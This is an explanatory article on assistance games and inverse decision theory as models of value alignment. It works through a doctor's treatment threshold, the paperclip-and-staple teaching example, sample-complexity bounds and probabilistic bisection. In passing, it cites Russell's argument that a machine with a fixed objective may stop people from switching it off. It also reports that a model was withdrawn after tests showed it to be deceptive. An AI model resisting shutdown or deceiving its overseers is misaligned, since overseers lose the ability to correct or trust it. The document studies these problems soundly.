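# Algorithms for cooperative inverse decision problems and what they guarantee about value alignment

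## What is the problem, and what would a guarantee say?

A cooperative inverse decision problem has two players, a person who knows their own preferences and a machine that doesn't know them. In an ordinary decision problem, the preferences are given and the task is to find the best decision. In an inverse problem, the machine infers the preferences from the person's decisions. The problem is cooperative because the same preferences set the score for both players. Researchers use it as a mathematical model of value alignment, the task of getting a machine to pursue what people actually want. They have proved quite a few theorems about it since 2016, and nearly all of them depend on assumptions about how the person behaves.

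### A doctor and a program

An emergency-room doctor might work with a diagnostic program that computes, for each patient with chest pain, an accurate probability p of a heart attack. These probabilities alone don't determine whom to treat. Treating everyone above 2 per cent would put many healthy people through needless treatment, while waiting for 50 per cent would send some people home to die. The right cut-off depends on how bad a missed heart attack is compared with a false alarm, and the program has no access to the doctor's view on that.

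*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) uses an emergency-room case like this one to introduce inverse decision theory, the study of how to recover such a weighing from someone's yes-or-no decisions. In *Cooperative Inverse Decision Theory for Uncertain Preferences*, by Robertson, Zhang and Koyejo (2023), a doctor and a computer work out the weighing together, with the computer choosing the cases. The doctor decides cases instead of simply stating the number because, as Robertson and colleagues point out, people find it easier to decide about an actual case than to reason about the trade-off in the abstract.

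A false alarm has a loss of θ and a missed heart attack has a loss of 1 − θ, where θ, the *reward parameter*, is between 0 and 1. Treating a patient is a mistake only if the patient is healthy, so its expected loss is θ(1 − p). Sending the patient home has an expected loss of (1 − θ)p. Treating has the smaller expected loss whenever p is greater than θ, so θ determines how the doctor weighs the two errors and is also the probability above which the doctor should treat. For a doctor with θ = 0.1, a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, while for a doctor with θ = 0.5 the two are equally bad.

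The *state* is the situation at the moment of choice (here, the patient's chart). An *action* is something a player can do about it, and a *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every situation the player might face, such as "treat whenever p exceeds 0.1". The *reward* is the score, here the negative of the cost.

### Learning θ from what the doctor does

The program begins with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the values θ might have. After each decision it revises that distribution by Bayes' rule: multiply the old probability of each θ by the probability that a doctor with that θ would have acted as this one did, then rescale so that everything adds up to one. For an action a in state s,

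new b(θ) ∝ P(a | s, θ) × old b(θ).

The running distribution b is the program's *belief*. The term P(a | s, θ) is a model of the doctor, and a great deal hangs on it. If doctors never erred, a single decision could rule out half the possible thresholds. Real doctors do err, and the usual way to allow for it is the *Boltzmann-rational* model, under which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

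P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; θ)), with the sum running over all available actions a′.

Here Q(s, a; θ) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s, and β is the rationality constant. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β goes to infinity their choices approach optimality. *Human irrationality* (2021) calls this the most popular model of random human error in reward inference.

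Suppose the program's prior gives θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.5 equal probability, and the doctor treats a patient with p = 0.3. The values of treating and not treating differ by p − θ, so the formula gives the probability of treating as 1 / (1 + exp(−β(p − θ))). With β = 5, which describes a fairly erratic doctor, someone with θ = 0.1 treats this patient 73 per cent of the time and someone with θ = 0.5 does so 27 per cent of the time. The decision to treat raises the probability of θ = 0.1 from 50 to 73 per cent, and treating a second patient with the same p raises it to 88 per cent. The program would have learned nothing if it had assumed β = 0, while an infinite β would have made it certain of θ = 0.1 after one patient, whether or not that was correct.

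*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the Boltzmann formula from limited knowledge of a person's behavior. Suppose we know only that the person settles for an average reward that is some amount ε below the best possible. Many patterns of choice fit this description, and the Boltzmann formula gives the one that adds no further assumptions (the one with maximum entropy). The larger ε is, the smaller β is. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds another justification, in which a person has to spend energy to find out which option is best. It also notes that other models of noisy choice seem just as plausible at first, and that accurate inference will need richer models.

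Practice still stays close to the formula, though. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) presents it as the standard model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where engineers fit a reward function to people's comparisons between pairs of outputs, usually with one fixed β for everyone. With two options, the formula gives the same S-shaped curve as the doctor's. It allows for random mistakes, which are more frequent when little is at stake, but not for a consistent bias. If a doctor over-treats for a month after a lawsuit, a program using this model will mistake this bias for a preference.

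Losses in this example are linear in θ, so if we ignore any value in learning more, the program's best rule is to advise treatment whenever p exceeds the average θ under its belief. That average starts at 0.30 and falls to about 0.21 after the first decision, so the advice for a patient at 25 per cent changes from "don't treat" to "treat". A rule like this is a *best response*, meaning the policy with the highest reward when the other player's policy stays fixed.

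Two policies can be best responses to each other and still make a bad pair. For example, the program might show the doctor practice cases only to learn from the answers. If the program ignores the answers, the doctor gains nothing by answering carefully, and if the doctor answers carelessly, the program loses nothing by ignoring the answers. Neither can do better by changing alone, but both would do better if they changed together. So a theorem about best responses is weaker than one about the best *joint policy*, the pair of policies that earns the most.

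A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is a sequential decision problem for a single decision-maker who can't see the whole state. The decision-maker gets clues about the hidden part, keeps a belief about it, and chooses actions both for their immediate reward and for what they reveal. If the doctor decides each case from θ and the chart alone, the program can treat the doctor as part of the environment, and it faces a POMDP whose hidden part is θ.

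*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses a kitchen example in which a person wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or a tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes) and can't tell the robot which. If the person chooses ingredients based only on the recipe and what has already been prepared, the robot's problem is a POMDP. If the person also considers what the robot will infer from those choices, the person's behaviour depends on the robot's belief, which in turn depends on how the robot interprets that behaviour. The problem is then a game, although it can be converted mathematically back into a larger POMDP.

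### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the general definition. The title is also their name for the model, with CIRL for short, and later papers call the same thing an *assistance game*. The players are a human H and a robot R, where "robot" covers any machine, and the game is a tuple

M = ⟨S, {A^H, A^R}, T, {Θ, r}, P₀, γ⟩.

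| Part | Meaning | In the doctor's case |
|---|---|---|
| S | States of the world, visible to both players | The charts, and what the staff have done so far |
| A^H, A^R | The actions open to the human and to the robot | Treat or don't; advise, or pick a case to show |
| T | Probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | The next patient, or the same one an hour later |
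| Θ, r | The possible reward parameters, and the shared reward function that depends on them | Thresholds from 0 to 1; minus the cost of errors |
| P₀ | Probability distribution over the first state and θ | The first patient, and the prior over thresholds |
| γ | Discount factor between 0 and 1 | How much later patients count |

Play begins with a random draw of the first state and θ from P₀. The human sees θ and the robot does not, though both know P₀. At each step, both players see the current state and choose their actions simultaneously. Each then sees the other's action, both collect the reward r(s, a^H, a^R; θ), and T generates the next state. θ stays the same throughout. The best joint policy is the pair of rules with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

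Both players collect the reward, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let the robot's policy depend only on the states and actions it has seen, not on the reward. Otherwise the robot could often work out θ from the rewards it received, without relying much on the human's behavior.

The turn-taking version requires hardly any changes, because each player has a do-nothing move for the other's turn. The 2016 paper uses this for apprenticeship, where the two take turns during a learning phase and the robot then acts alone. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a different turn-taking game, which runs for T rounds. In each round, the human sees the current θ and acts, then the machine sees that action and responds. The human's policy maps θ to an action, and the machine's policy maps the human's action to its own.

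The order matters because when the human moves first, the machine can learn something from the move before it replies, whereas with simultaneous moves it can use that information only a step later. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues depart from the original in two more ways. θ may change from round to round, provided nature fixes the whole sequence before play starts. Their machine does see the reward it earned, though it can't tell what its other replies would have earned.

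*AssistanceZero* (2025) traces the idea to work before 2016 by Fern and colleagues on "hidden-goal" problems. Those models treated the human as part of the environment, while Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the human a player, which is what allows the human to have a reason to teach. The games have also grown, from about ten possible values of θ or fewer in several earlier papers to roughly 10^400 in the *AssistanceZero* environment.

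### Whose reward it is

The robot's score comes from the human's reward, but the robot does not take on the human's desires. The example in the 2016 paper is coffee. A robot could infer from most people's behaviour in the morning that they want some. If it then adopted that reward function as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself, which wouldn't help the human. In the game, the robot's only objective is reward for the human, and only its estimate of what that involves changes. Coffee raises r when it reaches the human's cup, so the robot gains from holding coffee only if it is bringing it to the human.

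A shared score also removes the need to program teaching and learning as separate goals. The human has a reason to make a slightly worse decision now if it would show the robot something useful for later, and the robot has a reason to interpret that decision as teaching.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with the principal–agent problem in economics, where an employer designs incentives for an employee who has desires of their own. Their robot has no such desires, so misalignment can come only from its ignorance of θ. This is a big simplification, because it presupposes that engineers can build a machine that actually maximises the shared reward. The assistance-game theorems assume this too.

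Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-author of the 2016 paper, has long argued that the alternative, a fixed objective, is a mistake. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) explains his argument that nobody can write down every goal, exception and caveat with the right weights, or even know what the right weights are. A capable machine will pursue whatever list it gets, even if that means preventing people from switching it off.

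Russell took this up again in an October 2026 interview with The Information, published in *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, after OpenAI had scrapped a model meant for release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed it to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned. According to a Ukrainian report of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell calls the usual approach the "standard model". A person names a result, such as winning a chess game or getting to the airport, and the machine works out how to bring it about. That was fine for a laboratory robot that could do little more than roll to the lift and greet a visitor. It breaks down once a machine has many more options and acts in the wider world, where granting a badly worded wish literally can do harm, as it did for King Midas.

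But Russell doesn't think the solution is a machine that knows exactly what people want. InternetUA reports that he considers perfect alignment unattainable, regrets having used the term in 2014, and rejects the idea that engineers can align a system once and then leave it to run. This is in slight tension with the end of the 2016 paper, which expresses hope for machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". If converging means eventually knowing θ fully, Russell seems to have since given up on it. A machine could still pursue the weaker aim of serving the person well while it is unsure about θ, and several of the theorems concern this aim.

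### What a theorem can offer

The guarantees fall into six types, and their assumptions differ at least as much as their conclusions.

*Sample complexity* is the number of observations the machine needs for its estimate of θ to be within a chosen distance of the true value with a chosen probability. The result in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* requires a known distribution of cases and a doctor who decides optimally given their own θ, so it depends mostly on having a correct model of the person.

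A joint policy is *optimal* if no other pair of rules has a higher expected score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the optimal pair as the best the two players could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human saw θ. This requires the prior to be right and the human to follow the plan, and they concede that programming both players is "clearly infeasible in reality". Malik and colleagues note that the robot's half of the plan is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. They relax this condition to allow a human who errs in a known way, such as a Boltzmann-rational human whose β the robot knows. Robertson and colleagues prove optimality for their version of the doctor's problem, assuming a uniform prior and an expert who makes no mistakes.

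A *computational hardness* result guarantees that no efficient algorithm can reach a given standard on every game. An *approximation factor* is the share of the best achievable reward that an efficient algorithm is sure to get. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give algorithms that approach a factor of 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, over many rounds. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can beat that factor on every game unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a huge class of problems where most experts expect none. The hardness result assumes that RP ≠ NP, which is unproved, but it assumes nothing about people. It concerns the worst case, so a particular game, including the doctor's, may be much easier.

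*Regret* is the reward lost compared with a stated benchmark. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues set the benchmark at 63 per cent of what the best fixed joint policy, chosen in hindsight, would have earned, and they show that average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. Their guarantee needs no prior over θ, which is an advantage over the optimality theorems. But it requires the human to run a learning algorithm designed for the purpose, and the human's preferences must not change in response to earlier rounds. The machine has more freedom, since in the more general of their two results it can use any learning algorithm with the best possible worst-case performance at tracking a changing target.

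*Willingness to be corrected* means that the machine scores at least as well by letting the person overrule it or switch it off as by preventing this. The standard example is a small model called the off-switch game. For the result to hold, the machine must still be uncertain about θ and have a sound prior, and the person's interventions must reflect what they want. The machine gains nothing by deferring to someone who switches it off at random.

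## How much can a machine learn by only watching?

A program that watches an emergency room doctor's decisions can work out how the doctor weighs the two kinds of error, provided it sees enough patients and enough of them are borderline. Statisticians introduced inverse decision theory for treatment decisions like these in the mid-2000s, but they didn't establish how many decisions an observer would need to see. Cassidy Laidlaw and Stuart Russell did so in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*. They also found that uncertainty about the patients makes the doctor's preferences easier to learn, although earlier researchers had expected the opposite.

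### From four costs to one threshold

So far, a correct decision has cost the doctor nothing. That is rarely true, since treating a real heart attack also takes money and carries risks. A fuller account needs four costs, for example these:

| | Patient is healthy | Patient is having a heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Send home | 0 | 29 |
| Treat | 3 | 2 |

For a patient with probability p of a heart attack, the average loss is 3(1 − p) + 2p from treating and 29p from sending the patient home. Treating is at least as good when 3(1 − p) ≤ 27p, or p ≥ 0.1. This threshold equals 3/(3 + 27) and depends only on the extra loss from treating a healthy patient instead of sending them home, which is 3, and the extra loss from missing a heart attack instead of treating it, which is 27.

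Laidlaw and Russell prove that the same reduction works for any such table, as long as the right decision always costs less than the wrong one. Let C₁₀ be the cost of treating a healthy patient, C₀₁ the cost of sending a heart attack home, and C₀₀ and C₁₁ the costs of the two correct decisions. Then

c = (C₁₀ − C₀₀) / (C₁₀ − C₀₀ + C₀₁ − C₁₁),

and the doctor's best rule is to treat whenever p ≥ c. This c is the θ of the earlier example. The reduction does lose the scale of the costs. If all four were a thousand times larger, the doctor would treat exactly the same patients, so the program can learn that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm but not how bad either one is.

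### How many decisions it takes

Each decision puts a limit on c. If the doctor treats a patient at 14 per cent, c is at most 0.14, and if the doctor sends home a patient at 8 per cent, c is above 0.08. The program keeps the tightest limits it has seen and takes any number between them as its estimate. Laidlaw and Russell show that the estimate is within ε of the true c, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of decisions m satisfies

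m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p_c ε).

Here ε is the error we are willing to accept, δ is the chance we accept of exceeding it, and log is the natural logarithm. The density p_c measures how closely patients' probabilities cluster around the doctor's threshold, c. At least a fraction p_c × ε of all patients must have a probability between c and c + ε, and at least the same fraction must have one between c − ε and c. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then p_c = 1.

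The proof uses the two strips of width ε on either side of c. Once the data include a patient in each strip, the program's limits are tight enough. The chance that one patient falls outside the upper strip is at most 1 − p_c ε, so the chance that all m patients do is at most (1 − p_c ε)^m, which is less than exp(−m p_c ε). The same bound holds for the lower strip. If we allow each strip a failure probability of δ/2 and solve for m, we get the bound on the number of patients.

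For evenly spread patients, an error of one percentage point (ε = 0.01) and 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05), the bound is log(40)/0.01, or about 369 decisions. Raising the confidence to 99 per cent increases it to only about 530. Reducing the error to a tenth of a percentage point, still at 95 per cent confidence, increases it to about 3,700. The mix of patients matters just as much as the precision. If only a fifth as many patients fall near the threshold (p_c = 0.2), the bound rises from 369 to about 1,845.

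A better algorithm couldn't improve on this by much. Laidlaw and Russell prove that for any algorithm there is some problem on which it needs at least log(1/(2δ)) / (8 p_c ε) decisions. In the worked example that is only about 29, so there is a fairly wide gap between the number of decisions proven necessary and the number proven sufficient. But as ε or p_c shrinks, both numbers grow in the same way, and no algorithm can avoid that growth.

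### Why clear-cut cases reveal nothing

Suppose every chart left no doubt, so that p was always 0 or 1. A doctor with c = 0.1 and a doctor with c = 0.9 would then treat the same patients, and an observer couldn't tell them apart even after a million decisions. Laidlaw and Russell show that in this case, for any ε below a quarter, any algorithm and any number of observed decisions, there is a value of c for which the algorithm's estimate is off by at least ε at least half the time.

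In one of their examples, an official decides whether to quarantine a traveller. Nobody would quarantine a traveller who has a perfectly reliable negative test, so that decision reveals nothing about how the official weighs public health against freedom of movement. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, reasonable officials will disagree, so the decision reveals something about how each official weighs the two.

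The cases that reveal most are probably also the hardest for people to decide, as Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge, but their bound assumes that the doctor gets even these right. A Boltzmann-rational doctor with β = 5 and a threshold of 0.1 would treat a patient at 11 per cent only 51 per cent of the time. After a few hundred such decisions, probably no threshold would fit them all.

The program can still average out the noise if it knows β. It then needs roughly 12,600 decisions instead of 369 for the same precision and confidence, according to a standard large-sample calculation that again assumes evenly spread patients. The number also grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so halving the error takes four times as many decisions. For a much steadier doctor with β = 100, it drops to around 400. So 369 is a reasonable guide when the doctor's wobble around the threshold is about as small as the precision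 we want, but it is far too low when the wobble is much larger.

### Doctors who don't use the whole chart

Laidlaw and Russell are more interested in people who ignore information than in people who choose at random. An emergency-room doctor is unlikely to choose at random when a patient is obviously having a heart attack, but might well ignore half the chart on a busy night. They model such a decision-maker as picking the best rule from a restricted set, such as all the rules that use only blood pressure and heart rate.

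Suppose a patient's full chart implies a 60 per cent chance of a heart attack, but their blood pressure and heart rate alone imply 5 per cent. A doctor with c = 0.1 who looks only at those two readings will send the patient home. An observer who assumes that the doctor read the full chart will wrongly conclude that c is above 0.6. An observer who knows which readings the doctor used can correctly conclude only that c is above 0.05.

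When the observer knows the restricted set, the bound stays the same, except that p_c now refers to the probabilities the doctor was effectively working with. This assumes that raising c may turn some treatments into non-treatments but never the reverse, which is true of rules based on a fixed part of the chart. The program can then do better than the doctor by the doctor's own standards, because it can apply c = 0.1 to the full chart and treat the patient at 60 per cent, whereas a program that copied the doctor's decisions would repeat the mistake.

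If the observer doesn't know which parts of the chart the doctor uses, it has to work that out along with c. The sufficient number of decisions becomes

m ≥ Õ[(α/ε + 1/ε²) × (d + log(1/δ)) / p_c],

where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors, so the formula gives a rate of growth and not a head count. The number d (the VC dimension, a standard measure from learning theory) grows with the variety of rules the doctor might be using. For a doctor who relies on s readings out of n on the chart, the term that replaces d is only s × log n, so a long chart does little harm if the doctor uses a small part of it.

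The 1/ε² is more of a problem, because at ε = 0.01 it is 10,000, compared with 100 for 1/ε. Laidlaw and Russell construct a case in which every algorithm needs a number of decisions proportional to 1/ε², so at least some of this requirement is unavoidable.

The remaining symbol, α, limits how abruptly two sets of rules can diverge as c changes. Without some limit of this kind, the observer can fail completely. In a counterexample from the paper's appendix, a chart has two readings that are always both above normal or both below it. One decider looks only at the first reading and has c = 0.4, while another looks only at the second and has c = 0.6. The probabilities are such that each decider treats a patient exactly when the reading they look at is above normal. The two therefore make the same decision about every patient, and the observer cannot tell which one it is watching, however many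 decisions it sees.

If the observer assumes only that the doctor's average loss is close to the best possible, even unlimited data may not identify c, because the same rule can be exactly optimal for one value of c and nearly optimal for another. The observer also needs to know something about how the doctor falls short.

All these results depend on two other assumptions. The observer must know the true probability for every chart, which Laidlaw and Russell concede is rare in practice. The doctor must also minimise expected loss, but psychologists have plenty of evidence that people often don't when outcomes are uncertain.

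Where the assumptions are roughly right, though, the method is useful for auditing as well as building helpers. An auditor could estimate c separately for insured and uninsured patients. If the estimates were 0.1 for insured patients and 0.2 for uninsured patients, the doctor would be requiring twice the probability of a heart attack before treating someone without insurance. Comparing overall treatment rates wouldn't show this reliably, because one group might contain more sick people. In the evenly spread case, the auditor would need about 369 decisions from each group.

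### When the person knows that a machine is learning

So far, the doctor has been deciding cases without considering what the program might learn from them. This is odd behaviour in an assistance game, because the human also receives the reward from whatever the robot does later.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study this with their *apprenticeship game*, in which the robot acts alone in a deployment phase after a shared learning phase. It gets no more evidence during deployment, so its best policy, like the diagnostic program's, is to act on the average θ under its belief.

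Most work on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the inference of a reward function from behaviour, assumes that the human does the task as well as possible and ignores the observer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this *demonstration by expert*. If the human does behave this way, the robot's best response is to use ordinary IRL and then act on the average θ. They prove that in some apprenticeship games, the human does better by not acting like an expert when the robot responds this way. In those games, expert demonstration and IRL are not best responses to each other, so together they can't be the optimal joint policy.

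### Paperclips and staples

The proof is an example in which a human wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ, and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot's prior for θ is uniform between 0 and 1. First the human makes two items, either two of one kind or one of each. The robot watches, and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. After seeing two staples, the robot knows only that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. It then makes 90 staples, because they are worth 67.5 on average, while a mixed batch of 50 staples and 50 paperclips is worth 50. By symmetry, it makes 90 paperclips after seeing two paperclips. An expert would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5, so a robot that sees one of each infers this value. It then makes the mixed batch, which is still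 worth 50, while 90 of either item would be worth 45.

A human who anticipates these responses is really choosing among three totals:

| Human makes | Robot makes | Combined output | Worth to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 of each | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92 paperclips | 92θ |

Making one of each is at least as good as making two staples when 92(1 − θ) ≤ 51, or θ ≥ 41/92 ≈ 0.446. It is at least as good as making two paperclips when θ ≤ 51/92 ≈ 0.554. The human should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between these values, not just at θ = 0.5. At θ = 0.49, for example, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so the human loses 0.02 now but gains 4.10 when the robot makes the mixed batch.

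The robot has no reason to change its responses after the human makes this switch. When the human chooses one of each, θ is now between 0.446 and 0.554. The average is still 0.5, so the mixed batch is still the robot's best response. The two policies are now best responses to each other.

Averaged over all values of θ, expert demonstration earns exactly 69.00 and the human who anticipates the robot earns about 69.27. Teaching therefore improves the result by only 0.4 per cent, but this is enough for the theorem, which requires a strict improvement in just one game.

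The improvement is small because there was very little left to gain. If someone told the robot θ, the average total would be about 69.28, so the human's one adjusted move already captures 98 per cent of the possible benefit. With expert demonstration, the robot chooses the right batch for eight-ninths of all θ values. It chooses the wrong batch only when θ is between 4/9 and 5/9, where the person likes both items about equally and the mistake lowers the total by at most 5 units.

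If the robot could make 900 of one kind or 500 of each, the benefit of teaching would grow in proportion to everything else and remain about 0.4 per cent. But if it could make 60 of each instead of 50, and still 90 of a single kind, the human should make one of each for any θ between about 0.34 and 0.66, and the average gain would rise to 2.45, or about 3.5 per cent. The mixed batch would then be the right choice for many more people, and the robot would miss nearly all of them if it watched only expert demonstrations. Teaching is therefore worthwhile when efficient behaviour looks the same for people who need different things from the machine, and when giving them the wrong thing loses a lot of value.

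An anonymous reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked whether the result depends on the human and the robot having different abilities, and in this example it does. If the human could also make 90 of one kind or 50 of each, an expert with θ = 0.49 would choose the mixed batch anyway, and the robot could copy it. If the robot had only the human's three options, the mixed batch would never be worth more than the best single-item batch, so there would be nothing to teach. Teaching could also help a robot with the same abilities as the human, because the robot may later face a different situation from the one in the demonstration, where copying is not enough.

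### Choosing a demonstration that teaches

Trying every possibility works with three actions, but not when the human can choose among a huge number of paths. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer an approximate method for rewards that are linear in *features*, which are numerical descriptions of a state, such as how close it is to a landmark. Adding up each feature along a path gives the path's *feature counts*, and two policies with the same expected feature counts earn the same expected reward. A robot that uses IRL will therefore try to match the feature counts in the demonstration.

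The human's side of the method starts from the true θ. It first computes φ_θ, the feature counts that the robot would expect to see, on average, from someone with that θ. It then picks the single path τ that maximises

φ(τ)·θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²,

where φ(τ) stands for the path's own feature counts. The first term is the reward that the path earns. The second is a penalty for feature counts that differ from what the robot would expect, and η sets its weight. With η = 0 the formula returns the expert demonstration. Ideally the penalty would be the reward that the robot later loses through its mistaken inference, but that is expensive to compute, so the squared distance stands in for it.

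On a map with two areas of high reward, an expert walks straight to the better one and stays there. The robot learns where the best spot is and hardly anything else. The instructive path visits both areas, which earns a little less during the demonstration but teaches the robot much more about where the rewards are. That matters in deployment, where the robot starts from a random square and may be nearer to the second area.

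Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in simulation. The human steered the robot around a grid for the first half of the available time, starting from the middle. The robot then took over from a random position. The reward depended on either 3 or 10 features, each strongest at a known point on the map. The researchers drew 500 random reward parameters and tried both kinds of demonstration with each. They fixed η beforehand by cross-validation. The robot used maximum-entropy IRL, a standard algorithm that models people as noisily optimal.

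The main measure was regret, the value of the best policy for the true reward minus the value of the policy the robot followed. Two secondary measures were how far the inferred reward was from the true one, and how far apart the behaviours implied by those two rewards were. Instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures (F > 962 and p < 0.0001 for each). On the secondary measures, the advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10, presumably because there is less to teach.

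An F-value that large means the improvement was very consistent, but it doesn't measure how much reward the robot gained. The simulated human also knew exactly how the robot would interpret the path, which no real user does. Another reviewer wondered whether the advantage came from showing only one path. This concern seems fair, because several expert demonstrations from different starting points would probably have taken the robot through both areas without any deliberate teaching.

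A follow-up experiment varied how rational the robot expected the human to be, and regret was lowest at an intermediate setting. If the robot expects random behaviour, it learns nothing from any path. Expecting perfection leads to the paperclip problem, because many values of θ produce the same perfect path and the human cannot signal which is true. When the robot expects some noise, the human can communicate more about θ.

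### Do people teach like this?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predicted that experienced users would depart from expert behaviour in order to teach, and warned that designers who assume expert demonstrations should plan for it. There is some evidence from real people in Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a study they first presented in 2016. They modelled a *pedagogic* demonstrator, meaning one who acts partly to inform. This person imagines an observer who assumes ordinary, noisily optimal behaviour, and then favours the paths that would give that observer the most confidence in the true reward R:

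P(path | R) ∝ P(observer infers R | path)^α.

At α = 0 the demonstrator picks at random among the possible paths, and as α grows they settle on the most informative one. Similarly, someone teaching "even numbers" will pick 2, 18 and 202 over 2, 2 and 2, although both sets fit.

In the first experiment, 60 people recruited online moved around a small grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and others for how well a partner did after watching them. Reaching a goal reveals which one it was, but the people showing a partner still preferred routes that ruled out the other goals early. They approached from the more informative side 1.82 times per goal on average, compared with 1.05 for those only doing the task. They also swerved more on the way to the corner goal, which the model had not predicted, so people seem to signal in ways that it leaves out.

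The second experiment, with another 60 people, is closer to reward learning. Each of three tile colours was either safe or took away two points, and the demonstrators knew which. People who were just doing the task took efficient routes, while those showing it wandered across the safe colours and looped back over them. The showing group revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the doing group.

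Ho and colleagues then fed both sets of paths to a standard IRL algorithm, which treats every demonstrator as simply doing the task. The algorithm recovered the true rewards better from the people who were showing how to do it. So a machine can benefit from teaching even when its algorithm doesn't account for teaching, at least when the demonstrator teaches by visiting more of what is safe.

In both experiments, however, participants gave up little by teaching. They lost no points for the extra steps, and in the second experiment the two groups won about the same total. The human in the paperclip game has to accept a slightly worse result now for a better one later, and Ho and colleagues did not test whether people would do that.

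## How much faster does it learn when it chooses the questions?

A diagnostic program that picks which patient the doctor decides on next can find the threshold of a doctor who never errs to within one percentage point in six decisions. A program that only watches needs about 369. With a real doctor, the advantage depends on the pattern of errors near the threshold, and it shrinks to about a factor of two if the doctor is very erratic.

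### A game with one number to find

Robertson and colleagues model the choice of cases as a game they call cooperative inverse decision theory (CIDT). In each round, the machine picks a probability p and draws a patient whose chart implies it. The doctor answers 1 (treat) or 0 (send home), and the machine updates its belief about θ. After the last round, the machine gives a final estimate of θ, and both players receive the same score, which is the negative of the estimate's distance from the true θ.

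This is a very small assistance game. The state is the list of patients and answers so far. The robot acts by picking a patient, and the human acts by classifying that patient. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot in an assistance game can discard the history if it keeps the current state and its belief, so the CIDT machine can choose each question from its belief alone.

The score leaves out some things that matter in a hospital. The doctor gives up nothing by teaching through practice answers, unlike the person making paperclips and staples. The score also counts a five-point error in the threshold the same everywhere, though its effect varies. A program that uses 0.15 instead of 0.10 treats a miss as less than six times as bad as a false alarm, instead of nine times, while using 0.55 instead of 0.50 changes the ratio only from 1 to about 0.8. Robertson and colleagues chose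 distance because it doesn't depend on the mix of patients.

### Halving the range

The machine's side of the game is the *probabilistic bisection algorithm*, which Horstein published in 1963 for sending messages over a noisy channel. It needs a number α, the probability that an answer is correct, and runs as follows:

1. Start with a density f over the possible thresholds, usually flat from 0 to 1.
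2. Find the median of f, the point pₙ with half the belief on each side.
3. Show the doctor a patient with probability pₙ.
4. If the doctor treats, θ is probably at or below pₙ, so multiply f by 2α below pₙ and by 2(1 − α) above it. If the doctor sends the patient home, multiply by 2(1 − α) below and by 2α above.
5. Return to step 2 until the questions run out, then report the median.

Each side of the median holds half the belief, so after step 4 the total is still α + (1 − α) = 1.

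Algorithm 1 as printed has the two sides reversed in step 4, so anyone who implements it from the paper should check that step. After an answer of 1 it moves belief above pₙ, although the paper's text correctly takes an answer of 1 as evidence that the threshold is at or below pₙ. With α = 1, the printed version would drift towards 1 for every doctor with a threshold below one half and towards 0 for every doctor with a threshold above it. The error may come from the source of the paper's convergence results, *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation* (Frazier, Henderson and Waeber, 2016), which uses an answer of +1 to mean that the target lies to the right. It is probably only a misprint, since the paper's simulations do recover thresholds.

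Here is the corrected algorithm with α = 1 and a doctor whose threshold is 0.2:

| Question | Patient's probability | Answer | θ lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Treat | 0 and 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | Treat | 0 and 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | Send home | 0.125 and 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.1875 | Send home | 0.1875 and 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.21875 | Treat | 0.1875 and 0.21875 |

The median is now about 0.203, and the remaining range is 0.031 wide, so the estimate can be off by at most 0.016. A sixth question, at 0.203, halves the range again and reduces the largest possible error to 0.008. Nine questions are enough to get within a tenth of a percentage point, compared with about 3,700 decisions under the passive bound. Six questions are certain to get within one percentage point, whereas the 369 passive decisions do so with 95 per cent confidence.

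A program that chooses its questions needs fewer decisions from the doctor, but it doesn't need fewer charts. Given the same 369 charts that the watching program used, it can sort them by probability. The doctor's decisions switch from "send home" to "treat" at one place in the sorted list, so nine answers are enough to find that place, and the program can infer the other 360 decisions. Robertson and colleagues report this as an "exponential improvement" over *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*. The improvement depends on having charts close to each probability the program needs to ask about, so choosing doesn't help if every chart is clear-cut.

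### Why no other scheme does better

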